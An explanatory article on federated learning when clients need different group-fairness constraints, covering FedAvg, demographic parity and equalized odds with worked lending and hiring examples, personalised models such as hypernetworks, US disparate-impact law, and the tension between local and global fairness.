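# Federated learning when clients need different fairness constraints: hypernetworks and other ways to give each client its own model

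## Federated learning, group fairness and personalised models

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with whoever holds it. These holders, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changed model to a central server, which combines the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with tasks such as next-word prediction on phone keyboards in mind. Organisations that cannot pool their data have since taken up the idea. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) gives medical records as the classic case, because there may be many patients in total but their records sit in many separate health systems. Banks have a similar problem with fraud.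 In 2025 the bank-messaging network Swift announced a trial with 13 international banks, which tested federated learning and other privacy technology on ten million synthetic transactions, according to Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025).

Keeping raw records at their source lowers the privacy risk, which is why the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* calls federated learning promising. But McMahan and colleagues note that with a simple word-count model, the update a phone sends can still reveal exactly which words its owner typed.

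Many organisations that might use federated learning make decisions about people, and law or policy may require them to treat demographic groups alike. The definition of equal treatment can differ between organisations. One lender may have to approve men and women at equal rates, while another may have to have equal error rates for both. A single shared model would then have to meet several standards at once. The alternative is to let the clients learn together but give each its own model.

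### One round of federated averaging

The algorithm in the Google paper, federated averaging or FedAvg, is still the usual starting point. Training runs in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients, often at random, and sends them the current model weights.
2. Each chosen client k starts from those weights and makes a few passes of gradient descent over its own nₖ records. It ends with its own weights, wₖ.
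3. The clients send their new weights to the server.
4. The server averages them, counting each client in proportion to its number of records:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here n is the total number of records at the clients in that round. Suppose a bank with 9,000 records returns the value 0.20 for one weight in the network, and a bank with 1,000 records returns 0.60. The new value is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.24, and both banks start the next round from it.

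McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of neural networks produces a useful model. They trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images and then averaged their weights. The averaged network had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network when both had started from the same weights, but it performed badly when they had started from different random weights. In FedAvg, all clients start each round from the same weights, as in the successful case.

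A second reason to expect the method to work is that if every client took a single gradient step over all its data, the weighted average would equal one gradient step on the pooled data. FedAvg lets clients take many steps between averages, which gives up this exact equivalence but reduces communication. In the Google experiments, it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent. How much losing the equivalence harms the model depends on how alike the clients are.

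Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) across clients when each client's records look like a random draw from a common pool. They are non-IID when the distribution differs between clients, as it would between a hospital in a retirement town and one beside a university. With non-IID data, many local training steps pull each client's weights towards values that fit its own data. This effect is called client drift, and the average of the drifted models may not work well for any client.

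Taiwo, Nişan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity*, measured how much accuracy a shared model loses when clients hold different data. They turned malicious programs into images and divided them among 50 clients, five of which took part in each round. On one dataset the model reached 99.0% accuracy with IID data, 96.8% with moderate skew in the malware families each client held, 83.9% with stronger skew and 47.6% in the most extreme case. Accuracy also became erratic from round to round. For banks that lend to somewhat different customers, for example, the moderate case is probably more relevant than the extreme one. Averaged over three datasets, moderate skew lowered accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points.

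Overall accuracy can hide large differences between classes. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025), ten clients trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 68.3% with IID data and 43.1% with severely skewed data. The model trained on skewed data still recognised 82.1% of birds, but no cats or deer. Training a new final layer on the full training set, with the rest of the network frozen, brought accuracy back to 64.7%, so much of the information about the lost classes had survived the averaging. A good part of the fault therefore lay in the last step, from the network's internal features to its answer. This is a reason to think that clients might share most of a network but each keep their own version of the end.

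Salazar, Araujo and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) that FedAvg gives the most weight to the clients with the most data, which can leave protected groups under-represented if those clients do not reflect the wider population. In the two-bank example, the smaller bank counts for a tenth of the average even if it serves most of the minority applicants.

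### Fairness between groups and fairness between clients

Only a minority of the federated learning literature on "fairness" deals with group fairness, meaning equitable outcomes for groups of people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Salazar and colleagues found 231 works whose titles combined "federated" with words such as "fair", "bias" or "equal", but only 48 dealt specifically with group fairness.

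Much of the remaining work concerns the clients themselves. A common aim, called client parity or performance distribution fairness, is to make the model about equally accurate for every client, so that a small bank gets as good a model as a large one. Other researchers want every client to have an equal chance of being selected for a training round, or want rewards to match what each client contributes. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists seven notions of fairness, including group fairness, and organises the field by how well the model performs for clients and how capable clients are of taking part.

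A model can be equally accurate for every client and still treat demographic groups unequally. For example, a federation of banks could have a model that is right 80% of the time at every bank, which is perfect client parity, but that turns down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men at each of them. From here on, "fairness" means fairness between demographic groups.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

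Both metrics come from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts a model's decisions by whether they were right. In a lending example, a positive label means that the applicant would repay, and a positive prediction means that the model approves the loan. A true positive (TP) is an applicant who would repay and gets the loan, and a false negative (FN) is one who would repay but is refused. A false positive (FP) is an applicant who would default but gets the loan, and a true negative (TN) is one who would default and is refused.

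Here is an invented example with 100 applicants in each of two groups:

| Result | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay, approved (TP) | 48 | 26 |
| Would repay, refused (FN) | 12 | 14 |
| Would default, approved (FP) | 8 | 6 |
| Would default, refused (TN) | 32 | 54 |

The base rate (the share of a group whose true label is positive) is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The model classifies 80 applicants in each group correctly, so anyone who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

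Demographic parity requires every group to receive positive predictions at the same rate, regardless of the true labels. That rate is (TP + FP) divided by the size of the group. The model approves 56 of 100 applicants in group A and 32 of 100 in group B, so the demographic-parity gap is 0.56 − 0.32 = 0.24. Many papers call the metric statistical parity and the gap the statistical parity difference (SPD).

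Equalized odds, defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires the prediction to be independent of the group among people with the same true label. For a yes-or-no decision, the groups must have the same true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), and the same false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN).

- True positive rate: 48/60 = 0.80 in group A and 26/40 = 0.65 in group B, a difference of 0.15.
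- False positive rate: 8/40 = 0.20 in group A and 6/60 = 0.10 in group B, a difference of 0.10.

A common way to calculate the equalized-odds gap is to take the larger of these two differences, which is 0.15. Another is to average them, which gives 0.125. Papers use the abbreviation EOD for more than one such formula, and some use it for equal opportunity, a weaker requirement that covers only the true positive rate. Published EOD figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

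The lender violates demographic parity because group B gets far fewer loans. It violates equalized odds because a creditworthy applicant in group B has a 35% chance of refusal, compared with 20% in group A. As Salazar and colleagues describe, critics object that demographic parity ignores individual merit, while defenders value it when the aim is equal representation or correcting a systemic bias. A perfectly accurate model always satisfies equalized odds, but it fails demographic parity whenever the base rates differ.

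### Intervening before, during or after training

A developer who finds such gaps can address them at three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training. The lender might add copies of under-represented cases, correct labels it believes are biased, or convert the records into a form that carries little information about the sensitive attribute.

In-processing changes the training, usually by adding a constraint or a penalty to the loss so that gradient descent reduces the fairness gap along with the prediction errors. Another method trains a second model to infer the sensitive attribute from the first model's predictions, and trains the first model to make that inference fail.

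Post-processing adjusts a trained model's decisions without changing the model, typically by setting a different approval threshold for each group. In the example, lowering group B's threshold to approve 24 more applicants would close the demographic-parity gap. At least ten of those 24 would default, because only 14 of group B's rejected applicants are creditworthy. Separate thresholds also require the lender to know each applicant's group when deciding.

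Federation makes this harder because the server has access to neither the records nor the sensitive attributes, so it cannot rebalance the combined data or measure a fairness gap on them directly. A client can apply any of the three kinds of intervention to its own data. But if the server then averages that client's weights with those of the other clients, FedAvg does not guarantee that the resulting model keeps the fairness the client trained for.

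### A separate model for each client

In personalised federated learning, clients learn from one another, but each ends up with its own model instead of a single shared one. In FedPer, a simple design, clients share the lower layers of a network and keep separate upper layers. This fits the evidence that much of the harm from skewed data occurs at the final layer.

In *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, Manjah, Remacle and colleagues compared ways of training a model to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They divided one database of hospital records among simulated hospitals. When the division was uneven, local-only training, in which each hospital uses only its own data, reached a mean accuracy of 0.762. FedAvg reached 0.806, and FedPer, the personalised method, reached 0.831. The hospital with the worst result gained more from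 personalisation, with an accuracy of 0.757 under FedAvg and 0.822 under FedPer. When the division was more even, FedAvg and FedPer tied, and on a second, synthetic dataset FedPer did no better on average than local-only training. Personalisation therefore seems to help when clients differ, but a client still has to check that joining gives it a better model than training alone.

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. In *Personalized Federated Learning using Hypernetworks* (2021), Shamsian and colleagues put one on the server and trained it to produce a different model for each client from a learned vector that represents that client.

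Researchers developed these methods mainly for clients whose data differ, but clients may also differ in the fairness constraints they must enforce. In *Robust Personalized Federated Learning under Demographic Fairness Heterogeneity*, Carey, Du and Wu (2022) imagine a federation of hospitals under future national rules, where a hospital in the United States enforces demographic parity and one in Spain enforces equalized odds. They call this situation fairness heterogeneity, and argue that a single model from ordinary federated learning would meet neither hospital's requirement. The federated group-fairness methods they reviewed offered little help because those methods required every client to enforce the same constraint.

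## Finding out which fairness constraint each client needs

In Carey and colleagues' example, each hospital joins the federation already knowing which fairness metric it must enforce. A real client may know only that it must not discriminate. Before training starts, someone has to turn that duty into a constraint that an algorithm can enforce, by specifying the metric, the sensitive attribute, the disadvantaged group and the tolerance, which is how large a departure from exact fairness the client will accept. Clients can differ on all four.

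### Four differences between clients

Clients may need different metrics because their mistakes harm people in different ways. A hospital that screens for a disease may need equalized odds, because a missed illness and a needless test both harm patients. If a charity that hands out training places cares only about who gets one, demographic parity is enough.

A client's choice also depends on what it can measure. Equalized odds requires true labels, and a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The lender can count its approvals exactly but can only estimate its error rates, which is a practical reason to use demographic parity even if it would prefer equalized odds.

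The sensitive attribute can also differ between clients. Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2025), who present *FeDa4Fair*, a software library for testing fair federated learning, give a hypothetical example of two hospitals. One has data that disadvantages an ethnic group because of who lives nearby, and the other has data that disadvantages one gender because of how the hospital collects it. They call this Attribute-Bias. If the federation corrects only for gender, the hospital with the ethnic gap gets no help and may end up worse off.

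Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) point out in *Fairness in Federated Learning* that legal, institutional and social conditions shape what data each client can collect. A hospital that does not record race, for example, has no direct way to enforce a fairness constraint on it.

Clients that agree on the attribute may still have different disadvantaged groups. If the attribute is race, one client's model might be least fair to African-American people and another's to Asian people. Heilmann and colleagues call this Value-Bias because the bias affects different values of the same attribute. They warn that standard methods correct the gap that is largest across the federation, so a client with a different problem may see no improvement.

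Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose two banks of equal size each have equal numbers of male and female applicants. One approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the other does the reverse. Across both banks, the approval rate is 50% for each sex, so global fairness, measured on all clients' populations combined, is perfect. Local fairness, measured on each bank's own applicants, is poor, with a demographic-parity gap of 0.20 at each bank.

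A client can look for its own gaps before it joins. Heilmann and colleagues train a model on each client's data alone and compare every group's rate of positive predictions with the rate for everyone else. For a yes-or-no decision, their measure, demographic disparity (DD), comes to:

DD = max over groups z of | P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z ≠ z) |

Here Ŷ is the prediction and Z is the sensitive attribute. Suppose three equally sized groups have approval rates of 50%, 50% and 20%. The last group is 30 points below the average of the other two, and each of the others is 15 points above its own comparison group, so DD is 0.30. Repeating the calculation for sex, race and so on shows which attribute has the largest gap, and the group that produces the maximum is the one that differs most from the rest. DD doesn't show the gap's direction, though. It would still be 0.30 if the last group's approval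 rate were 80%, so the client has to note whether the group gets too few positive decisions or too many.

In one benchmark built from US census data, each state and Puerto Rico is a client. The group with the largest gap was "Others" in 24 clients, Alaska Native or American Indian in 16, African-American in 9 and Asian in 2. Heilmann and colleagues had removed some records to strengthen the bias, so these counts illustrate the problem but do not measure how common it is.

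Finding a bias in a client's data or model does not establish which fairness constraints the client is required to meet. For example, a bank's largest gap may be by race while its regulator asks only about sex. The bank may decide to apply fairness constraints for both attributes.

Finally, clients may differ in how large a gap between groups they tolerate. One may accept a gap of 0.10 and another only 0.05. Heilmann and colleagues set a target of 0.05 for the gap between the sexes when they tested one fairness method, but it applied to the shared model as a whole, with no formal guarantee for any single client. Some rules state the tolerance as a ratio between groups' rates instead of a difference. If one group's approval rate must be at least 80% of another's, the permitted gap is 10 points when the higher rate is 50%, but only 2 points when it is 10%.

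### What existing law requires

Carey and colleagues wrote in 2022 that fairness regulation would probably arrive "eventually". In their hypothetical example, an American hospital must enforce demographic parity and a Spanish one must enforce equalized odds. They cite no law that requires either, and the laws they do name, the EU's GDPR and the US health-privacy law HIPAA, concern privacy. Existing American employment law matches only part of the example.

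The rule closest to demographic parity is the four-fifths rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four US federal agencies adopted to help employers comply with discrimination law. If a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact.

If the lender with approval rates of 56% and 32% were an employer choosing applicants, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.57, well below the four-fifths test's threshold of 0.80. Raising the lower rate to 45% would bring the ratio just above 0.80 but still leave a gap of 0.11 between the rates. An employer can therefore pass the four-fifths test and fail a demographic-parity constraint with a tolerance of 0.05.

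The threshold is also only a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

Under the guidelines, an employer that fails the test can keep its procedure and its unequal selection rates if it validates the procedure, for example by showing that scores predict job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. That provision suits machine learning, because a developer usually trains several candidate models and can check whether one with a smaller gap in selection rates predicts just as well.

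The guidelines cover employment decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. They would apply to a hospital's model for shortlisting nurses but not to its model for predicting which patients will return. They do not extend to the federal laws on age and disability discrimination.

The statute behind the guidelines, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, does not specify a metric. According to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the claimant has to show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

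This test sets no numerical threshold and does not limit differences in error rates. The four-fifths rule sets a threshold, but only for selection rates. Neither requires equalized odds, so an American employer that enforces equalized odds is following its own policy.

The legal position changed during 2026. In the same opinion, dated 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges that the guidelines are still in effect but concludes that they are unconstitutional. It argues that they create liability for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related and would limit liability to irrational or arbitrary ones.

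The opinion is the executive branch's view, not a court ruling, but agencies have acted on it. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations. That change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to go further and has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports a target of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for its effective date, but no final rule had appeared by the time of its article. The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate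 Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims because an agency cannot repeal a statute by withdrawing its guidelines.

An American employer that wants to enforce demographic parity by race may therefore be sued by rejected applicants if it ignores a large gap, or face a claim of intentional discrimination if it acts to close the gap. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral step counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven's fire department discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, because the department lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. Training a model with a racial-parity constraint is open to a similar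 objection.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law. Burrows argues that AI screening tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain, and that the law applies the right test to any such tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel also treats job-relatedness as central, so the dispute is largely about how much an employer must prove. Under the guidelines, an employer whose procedure has adverse impact normally needs evidence of validity, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel would presume the procedure is job-related. That presumption matters a great deal with a complex model, because a score can look plausible without having much to do with the work.

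Knowing that a client is in the United States is not enough to determine which fairness constraint it needs. The client's lawyers have to name the rule, the decision it covers and the date they checked it. They also have to say whether the client may train a model to close a gap or should only measure it.

### Should clients choose for themselves?

Where the law does not specify a fairness metric, someone has to choose one, and Zhou and Goel argue in *Fairness Is Not Universal* that each client should choose its own. They argue that fairness depends on the local population, the field, the legal environment and the institution's values. Clients in one federation may differ in all of these, so a single definition will be wrong for some of them. Measuring the same metric separately at each client does not solve this, because the metric itself may be wrong for that client.

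They would let each client choose its metric, its sensitive attribute and how much accuracy to give up for fairness. A client could also skip fairness enforcement if its local context called for that. All clients in their experiments used equalized odds, so the experiments tested differences in data but not a mixture of metrics. The case for client choice therefore rests mainly on principle. Heilmann and colleagues add the practical reason that clients harmed by a shared model have little incentive to stay in the federation.

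If two banks enforce different fairness metrics, applicants with identical records might receive different answers from them. This conflicts with individual fairness, which Salazar and colleagues describe as similar outcomes for similar individuals. But banks that train separately already disagree about the same applicant, so the federation does not create the problem, and different laws may make some difference unavoidable. These arguments are weaker for two banks in the same city under the same law, which could agree on a common minimum and let either bank set a stricter standard.

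A client might also choose whichever metric is easiest to satisfy. Taik and colleagues warn that developers may select oversimplified fairness criteria for convenience. With a tolerance of 0.13, the lender from the earlier example fails on demographic parity and on the larger-difference version of equalized odds, but it can pass by switching to the averaged version, without changing any loan decisions.

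Imposing one metric on every client would prevent this, but that metric would not suit some clients. A better safeguard is to require each client to write down its metric, the exact formula and its reasons before it sees any results, and then to report the other common metrics too. A lender that reported an averaged equalized-odds gap of 0.125 beside a demographic-parity gap of 0.24 would at least have to justify its choice of metric. The same rules should apply to a client that opts out of fairness enforcement, since the opt-out is the part of Zhou and Goel's proposal most open to abuse.

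The most serious objection is that the client is not the person the decision affects. Taik and colleagues point out that in a federation of hospitals, the "client" is an entire hospital, while the model affects patients, physicians and administrators. Letting managers choose the metric gives the hospital autonomy, but its patients may still have no say. Taik and colleagues argue that affected communities should help shape the design, starting with who could be harmed and which errors matter most.

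Central control would not fix this, since whoever runs the server is usually even further from the patients than the hospital, which can at least consult them. Zhou and Goel also call for discussions with legal, ethical and domain experts and other stakeholders, so the two papers are closer than they first seem. The remaining problem is enforcement, because a client that chooses its own constraint could do so without consulting anyone, but the federation can make consultation a condition of joining.

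It is hard to judge how often clients would abuse the freedom to choose their own constraint. Taik and colleagues base their criticism on a review of 121 research papers, which is evidence of how researchers define fairness, not of how hospitals or banks would choose. Letting clients choose still seems the better default, provided they give reasons for each choice that others can check.

### A requirement sheet for three clients

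All of this can fit on a short form. In the invented example below, three organisations train a model together to shortlist applicants for nursing jobs. Each first trained a model on its own data to find its gaps.

| Item | Northfield | Ribera | Calder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of client | US hospital group | Spanish hospital group | US nursing agency |
| Metric | Demographic parity | Equalized odds, larger of the two differences | Demographic parity |
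| Sensitive attribute | Sex | Sex | Age |
| Group at a disadvantage | Men | Women | Applicants aged 50 and over |
| Result of its own model | Selects 30% of women and 21% of men: ratio 0.70, gap 0.09 | True positive rate 0.78 for men, 0.69 for women; false positive rate 0.12 and 0.08: gap 0.09 | Selects 40% of under-50s and 26% of older applicants: gap 0.14 |
| Tolerance | Ratio of at least 0.80 | Gap of at most 0.05 | Gap of at most 0.10 |
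| Reason | Four-fifths rule, last checked December 2026 | Own policy: wants qualified women to have an equal chance | Own policy: the four-fifths rule does not cover age |
| Source of true labels | Not needed for this metric | Two recruiters assess a random sample of all applicants | Not needed for this metric |
| Also reports | Equalized odds on a labelled sample | Demographic parity | Demographic parity by sex |
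| People consulted | Lawyers and the nurses' union | Lawyers, staff representatives and past applicants | Managers only |
| Still to settle | Whether it may lawfully train a model to close a sex gap | Whether its sample is large enough | Whether older nurses accept the tolerance |

Northfield and Ribera constrain the same attribute, but a different group is at a disadvantage in each, so combining their figures could hide both problems. Northfield's ratio also has to be converted into a gap in selection rates that the training can use. If Northfield continues to select 30% of women, it must select at least 24% of men, which allows a gap of up to 0.06.

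Ribera's labelled sample may be too small to check whether it meets its tolerance. If the sample contains 150 qualified men and 150 qualified women, the standard error of the difference between their true positive rates is about 0.05, as large as the tolerance. Ribera would then need a bigger sample to show that it has met its standard. Calder's constraint is the simplest to enforce, but its tolerance is the least well justified because it has not yet asked any older nurses.

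## Checking whether one shared model could satisfy every client

Northfield needs demographic parity by sex, and Ribera wants equalized odds by sex. One model for both would be simpler to train and audit than two, and applicants with identical records would get the same answer from both clients. So before building anything more complicated, the federation should check whether such a model could exist, which depends largely on base rates.

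### Why demographic parity and equalized odds conflict

If a group's base rate is p, qualified people make up p of the group, and the model selects them at its true positive rate (TPR). Unqualified people make up the other 1 − p, and the model selects them at its false positive rate (FPR). This gives:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. If their base rates are p₁ and p₂, subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves:

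gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × (p₁ − p₂)

Suppose a lender has base rates of 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and its model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups. The model approves 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 of group A and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 of group B. The gap is 0.18, which matches the formula's (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.3).

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. A model whose TPR equals its FPR approves creditworthy and uncreditworthy people equally often, which is no better than approving applicants at random. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, credits this result to Barocas and colleagues. The gap widens as the model gets better at telling the two kinds of applicant apart, because TPR − FPR grows. A perfect model would have a gap of 0.30, the full difference in base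 rates.

Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommends comparing base rates before enforcing demographic parity. This comparison depends on accurate labels. If past recruiters underrated women, for example, the measured base rates could differ by more than the true ones, and the calculated conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds would be too large.

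### How much room tolerances leave

Few clients require exact fairness, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the result to approximate fairness. For yes-or-no decisions, its inequality is:

|p₁ − p₂| × |TPR − FPR| ≤ parity gap + p × (TPR gap) + (1 − p) × (FPR gap)

The TPR and FPR on the left are those of one group, and p on the right is the base rate of the other. The weights p and 1 − p add up to one, so the last two terms together can't exceed the larger of the two error-rate gaps. With the larger-difference version of the equalized-odds gap, this gives a simpler test:

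|p₁ − p₂| × |TPR − FPR| ≤ demographic-parity gap + equalized-odds gap

In the lender's case, the two gaps must add up to at least 0.18 as long as TPR − FPR stays at 0.6 in either group. The lender can choose how to divide that total. Suppose it approves a random tenth of the group B applicants whom the model rejected. Group B's TPR rises to 0.82, its FPR to 0.28 and its selection rate to 0.442. The demographic-parity gap falls from 0.18 to 0.118, but the equalized-odds gap rises from zero to 0.08. A lender with tolerances of 0.12 and 0.08 could accept this model. Lowering group B's threshold should work better than approving people at random, but random approval keeps the arithmetic simple.

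With a tolerance of 0.05 on each metric, the gaps can add up to at most 0.10, so TPR − FPR can't exceed 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. The lender's model would lose nearly half of its ability to tell good applicants from bad ones. If the base rates differed by only 0.10, the limit would be 0.10 / 0.10 = 1, which TPR − FPR can never exceed anyway. If the lender needs a TPR − FPR above the limit, no model can meet both tolerances. Even below the limit, a suitable model may not exist, because the applicants' records may not contain enough information to build one.

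Another option is to weaken equalized odds to equal opportunity, which covers only the true positive rate. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, points out that this removes the incompatibility with demographic parity. But to keep group B's TPR at 0.8 and raise its selection rate to 0.56, the lender would need an FPR of 0.46 in group B, compared with 0.20 in group A. Nearly half of the people in group B who would default would get loans, which is bad for the lender and probably for the borrowers too.

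### Conflicts within a client and between clients

This arithmetic concerns one model and one population. If Ribera had to meet both metrics for its own applicants, a separate model would not help, because the same inequality would apply to it. Ribera would have to loosen a tolerance, drop or weaken a metric, or accept a less accurate model.

The conflict between Northfield and Ribera is different because each wants only one of the metrics. Giving each its own model resolves the conflict, since neither model has to satisfy both metrics. Fair Hypernetworks (FHN), the method of Carey and colleagues, addresses this conflict between clients, but it can't satisfy a client whose own requirements are incompatible.

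However, clients with different metrics don't always need different models. Suppose a shared model satisfies equalized odds at Ribera and has the same TPR and FPR for each sex at Northfield as at Ribera. The gap in selection rates at Northfield is then (TPR − FPR) times the difference between Northfield's base rates. Ribera's base rates don't matter, since Ribera has not asked for parity.

The requirement sheet allows Northfield a demographic-parity gap of 0.06 and Ribera an equalized-odds gap of 0.05. For a model with TPR − FPR of 0.6, the outcomes are:

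| Difference between Northfield's base rates | Northfield's gap under exact equalized odds | Could one model serve both? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | Yes, with exact equalized odds |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | Perhaps, if small differences in error rates offset part of the gap |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | No, because 0.18 exceeds the combined tolerances of 0.11 |

Northfield needs true labels to estimate its base rates for this check, but the labelled sample it uses to report equalized odds would be enough. The assumption that error rates carry over from Ribera is harder to defend. A Spanish applicant's record may predict performance better or worse than an American applicant's does, and the difference may not be the same for men and women. The table is therefore a reason to try a shared model or to give up on one early, but it doesn't replace measuring the model at both clients.

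### The same metric can still call for different models

*pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025) shows that clients with the same metric and sensitive attribute may still need different models. In its setting, the true label depends on the features and the sensitive attribute in the same way at every client, but the clients' applicants differ. Without a fairness constraint, the same classifier is the most accurate for every client, but once each client requires demographic parity on its own data, the most accurate classifier depends on which group is in the majority at that client.

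Suppose 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants would repay a loan, and two banks of equal size can predict repayment perfectly. At Bank 1, 80% of applicants are men, and at Bank 2, 80% are women. Each bank must approve both sexes at the same rate, so it has to make some deliberate mistakes. If it approves 60% of each sex, it makes no mistakes about men but wrongly approves 30% of women. If it approves 30% of each, its only mistakes are wrongly refusing 30% of men.

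| Approval rate for both sexes | Errors at Bank 1 | Errors at Bank 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 6% | 24% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% |

With its own model, each bank can choose the approval rate that suits its majority and get a 6% error rate. If men have similar records at both banks, and women do too, a shared model must use the same approval rate at both. The two banks' error rates then add up to 30% for any approval rate from 30% to 60%, compared with 12% for separate models. The shared model can be perfectly fair at both banks, so the conflict here is over accuracy.

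Lei and colleagues generalise this as a lower bound on the total accuracy lost by sharing a model. Their printed formula mistakenly adds up the differences in label probabilities before taking the absolute value, which always gives zero. Their proof instead uses the total variation distance between the groups' label distributions, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference in base rates. With that distance, the bound for the two banks is (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.3 = 0.18, which equals the difference between 30% and 12%.

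The example is idealised, because real banks can't predict repayment perfectly. It also needs a model that treats men and women differently. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, the best decision rule under demographic parity generally uses the sensitive attribute both to estimate each person's chance of repaying and to set the threshold. A bank that may not use sex in its decisions has fewer options, so it could benefit less from a separate model.

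An experiment by Lei and colleagues provides some support. They divided census records among five clients, one with mostly men and four with mostly women. With fairness-constrained training, the mostly male client had a demographic-parity disparity of 0.104 under the shared model and 0.037 when it trained alone. Accuracy was equal in both cases.

### Fairness at each client and across the federation

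Some federations also have to be fair as a whole. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital network. Each hospital uses the model on its own patients and has its own legal duties, but fairness across the network matters for disadvantaged groups. The paper defines the task as minimising error subject to one global fairness limit and a separate local limit for each client.

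Global fairness does not guarantee local fairness, as with the two banks whose opposite gaps cancelled out. Heilmann and colleagues call this the "illusion of fairness". Local fairness does not guarantee global fairness either. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, illustrate this with a college whose two departments act as the clients:

| Department | Women who applied | Men who applied | Acceptance rate for both sexes |
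| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 10 | 20% |
| B | 10 | 90 | 80% |

Each department accepts men and women at the same rate, yet the college accepts 26% of women and 74% of men, because most women apply to the department that rejects most applicants. When two clients each have perfect demographic parity, the global gap equals the difference between their selection rates times the difference between the share of women and the share of men who apply to one of them. Here the gap is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It would be zero if the same share of women as of men applied to each department.

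Wang and colleagues also prove that, in general, the global gap is at most the largest local gap plus a number that measures how much the mix of groups varies between clients. For demographic parity and two clients of equal size, this number is about 0.04 if women make up 51% of one client and 49% of the other. At 55% and 45%, it is 0.22, which is too large to guarantee much. The true gap at that split can't exceed 0.10 if both clients have exact local parity. Because the limit can be this loose, a federation that can add up its clients' counts should calculate the gap directly.

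Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, explain why the two kinds of fairness diverge. They measure disparity as mutual information, which is how much a decision reveals about a person's sex, in bits. For local disparity, they calculate this given that one already knows the client. They then split disparity into three parts:

- **Unique disparity** counts towards both local and global disparity. If both of two banks approve all men and no women, and the sexes are evenly spread between them, local and global disparity are each 1 bit.
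- **Redundant disparity** counts only towards global disparity. If one bank has 90% women and rejects everyone, and the other has 90% men and approves everyone, local disparity is zero and global disparity is 0.53 bits.
- **Masked disparity** counts only towards local disparity. If one bank approves only men and the other only women, again with the sexes evenly spread, local disparity is 1 bit and global disparity is zero.

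Removing all local disparity therefore makes the federation globally fair only if there is no redundant disparity. There is none when every client has the same proportions of each group. These results also hold when each client has its own model, so FHN or any other personalised method can make every client fair and still leave a large disparity across the federation.

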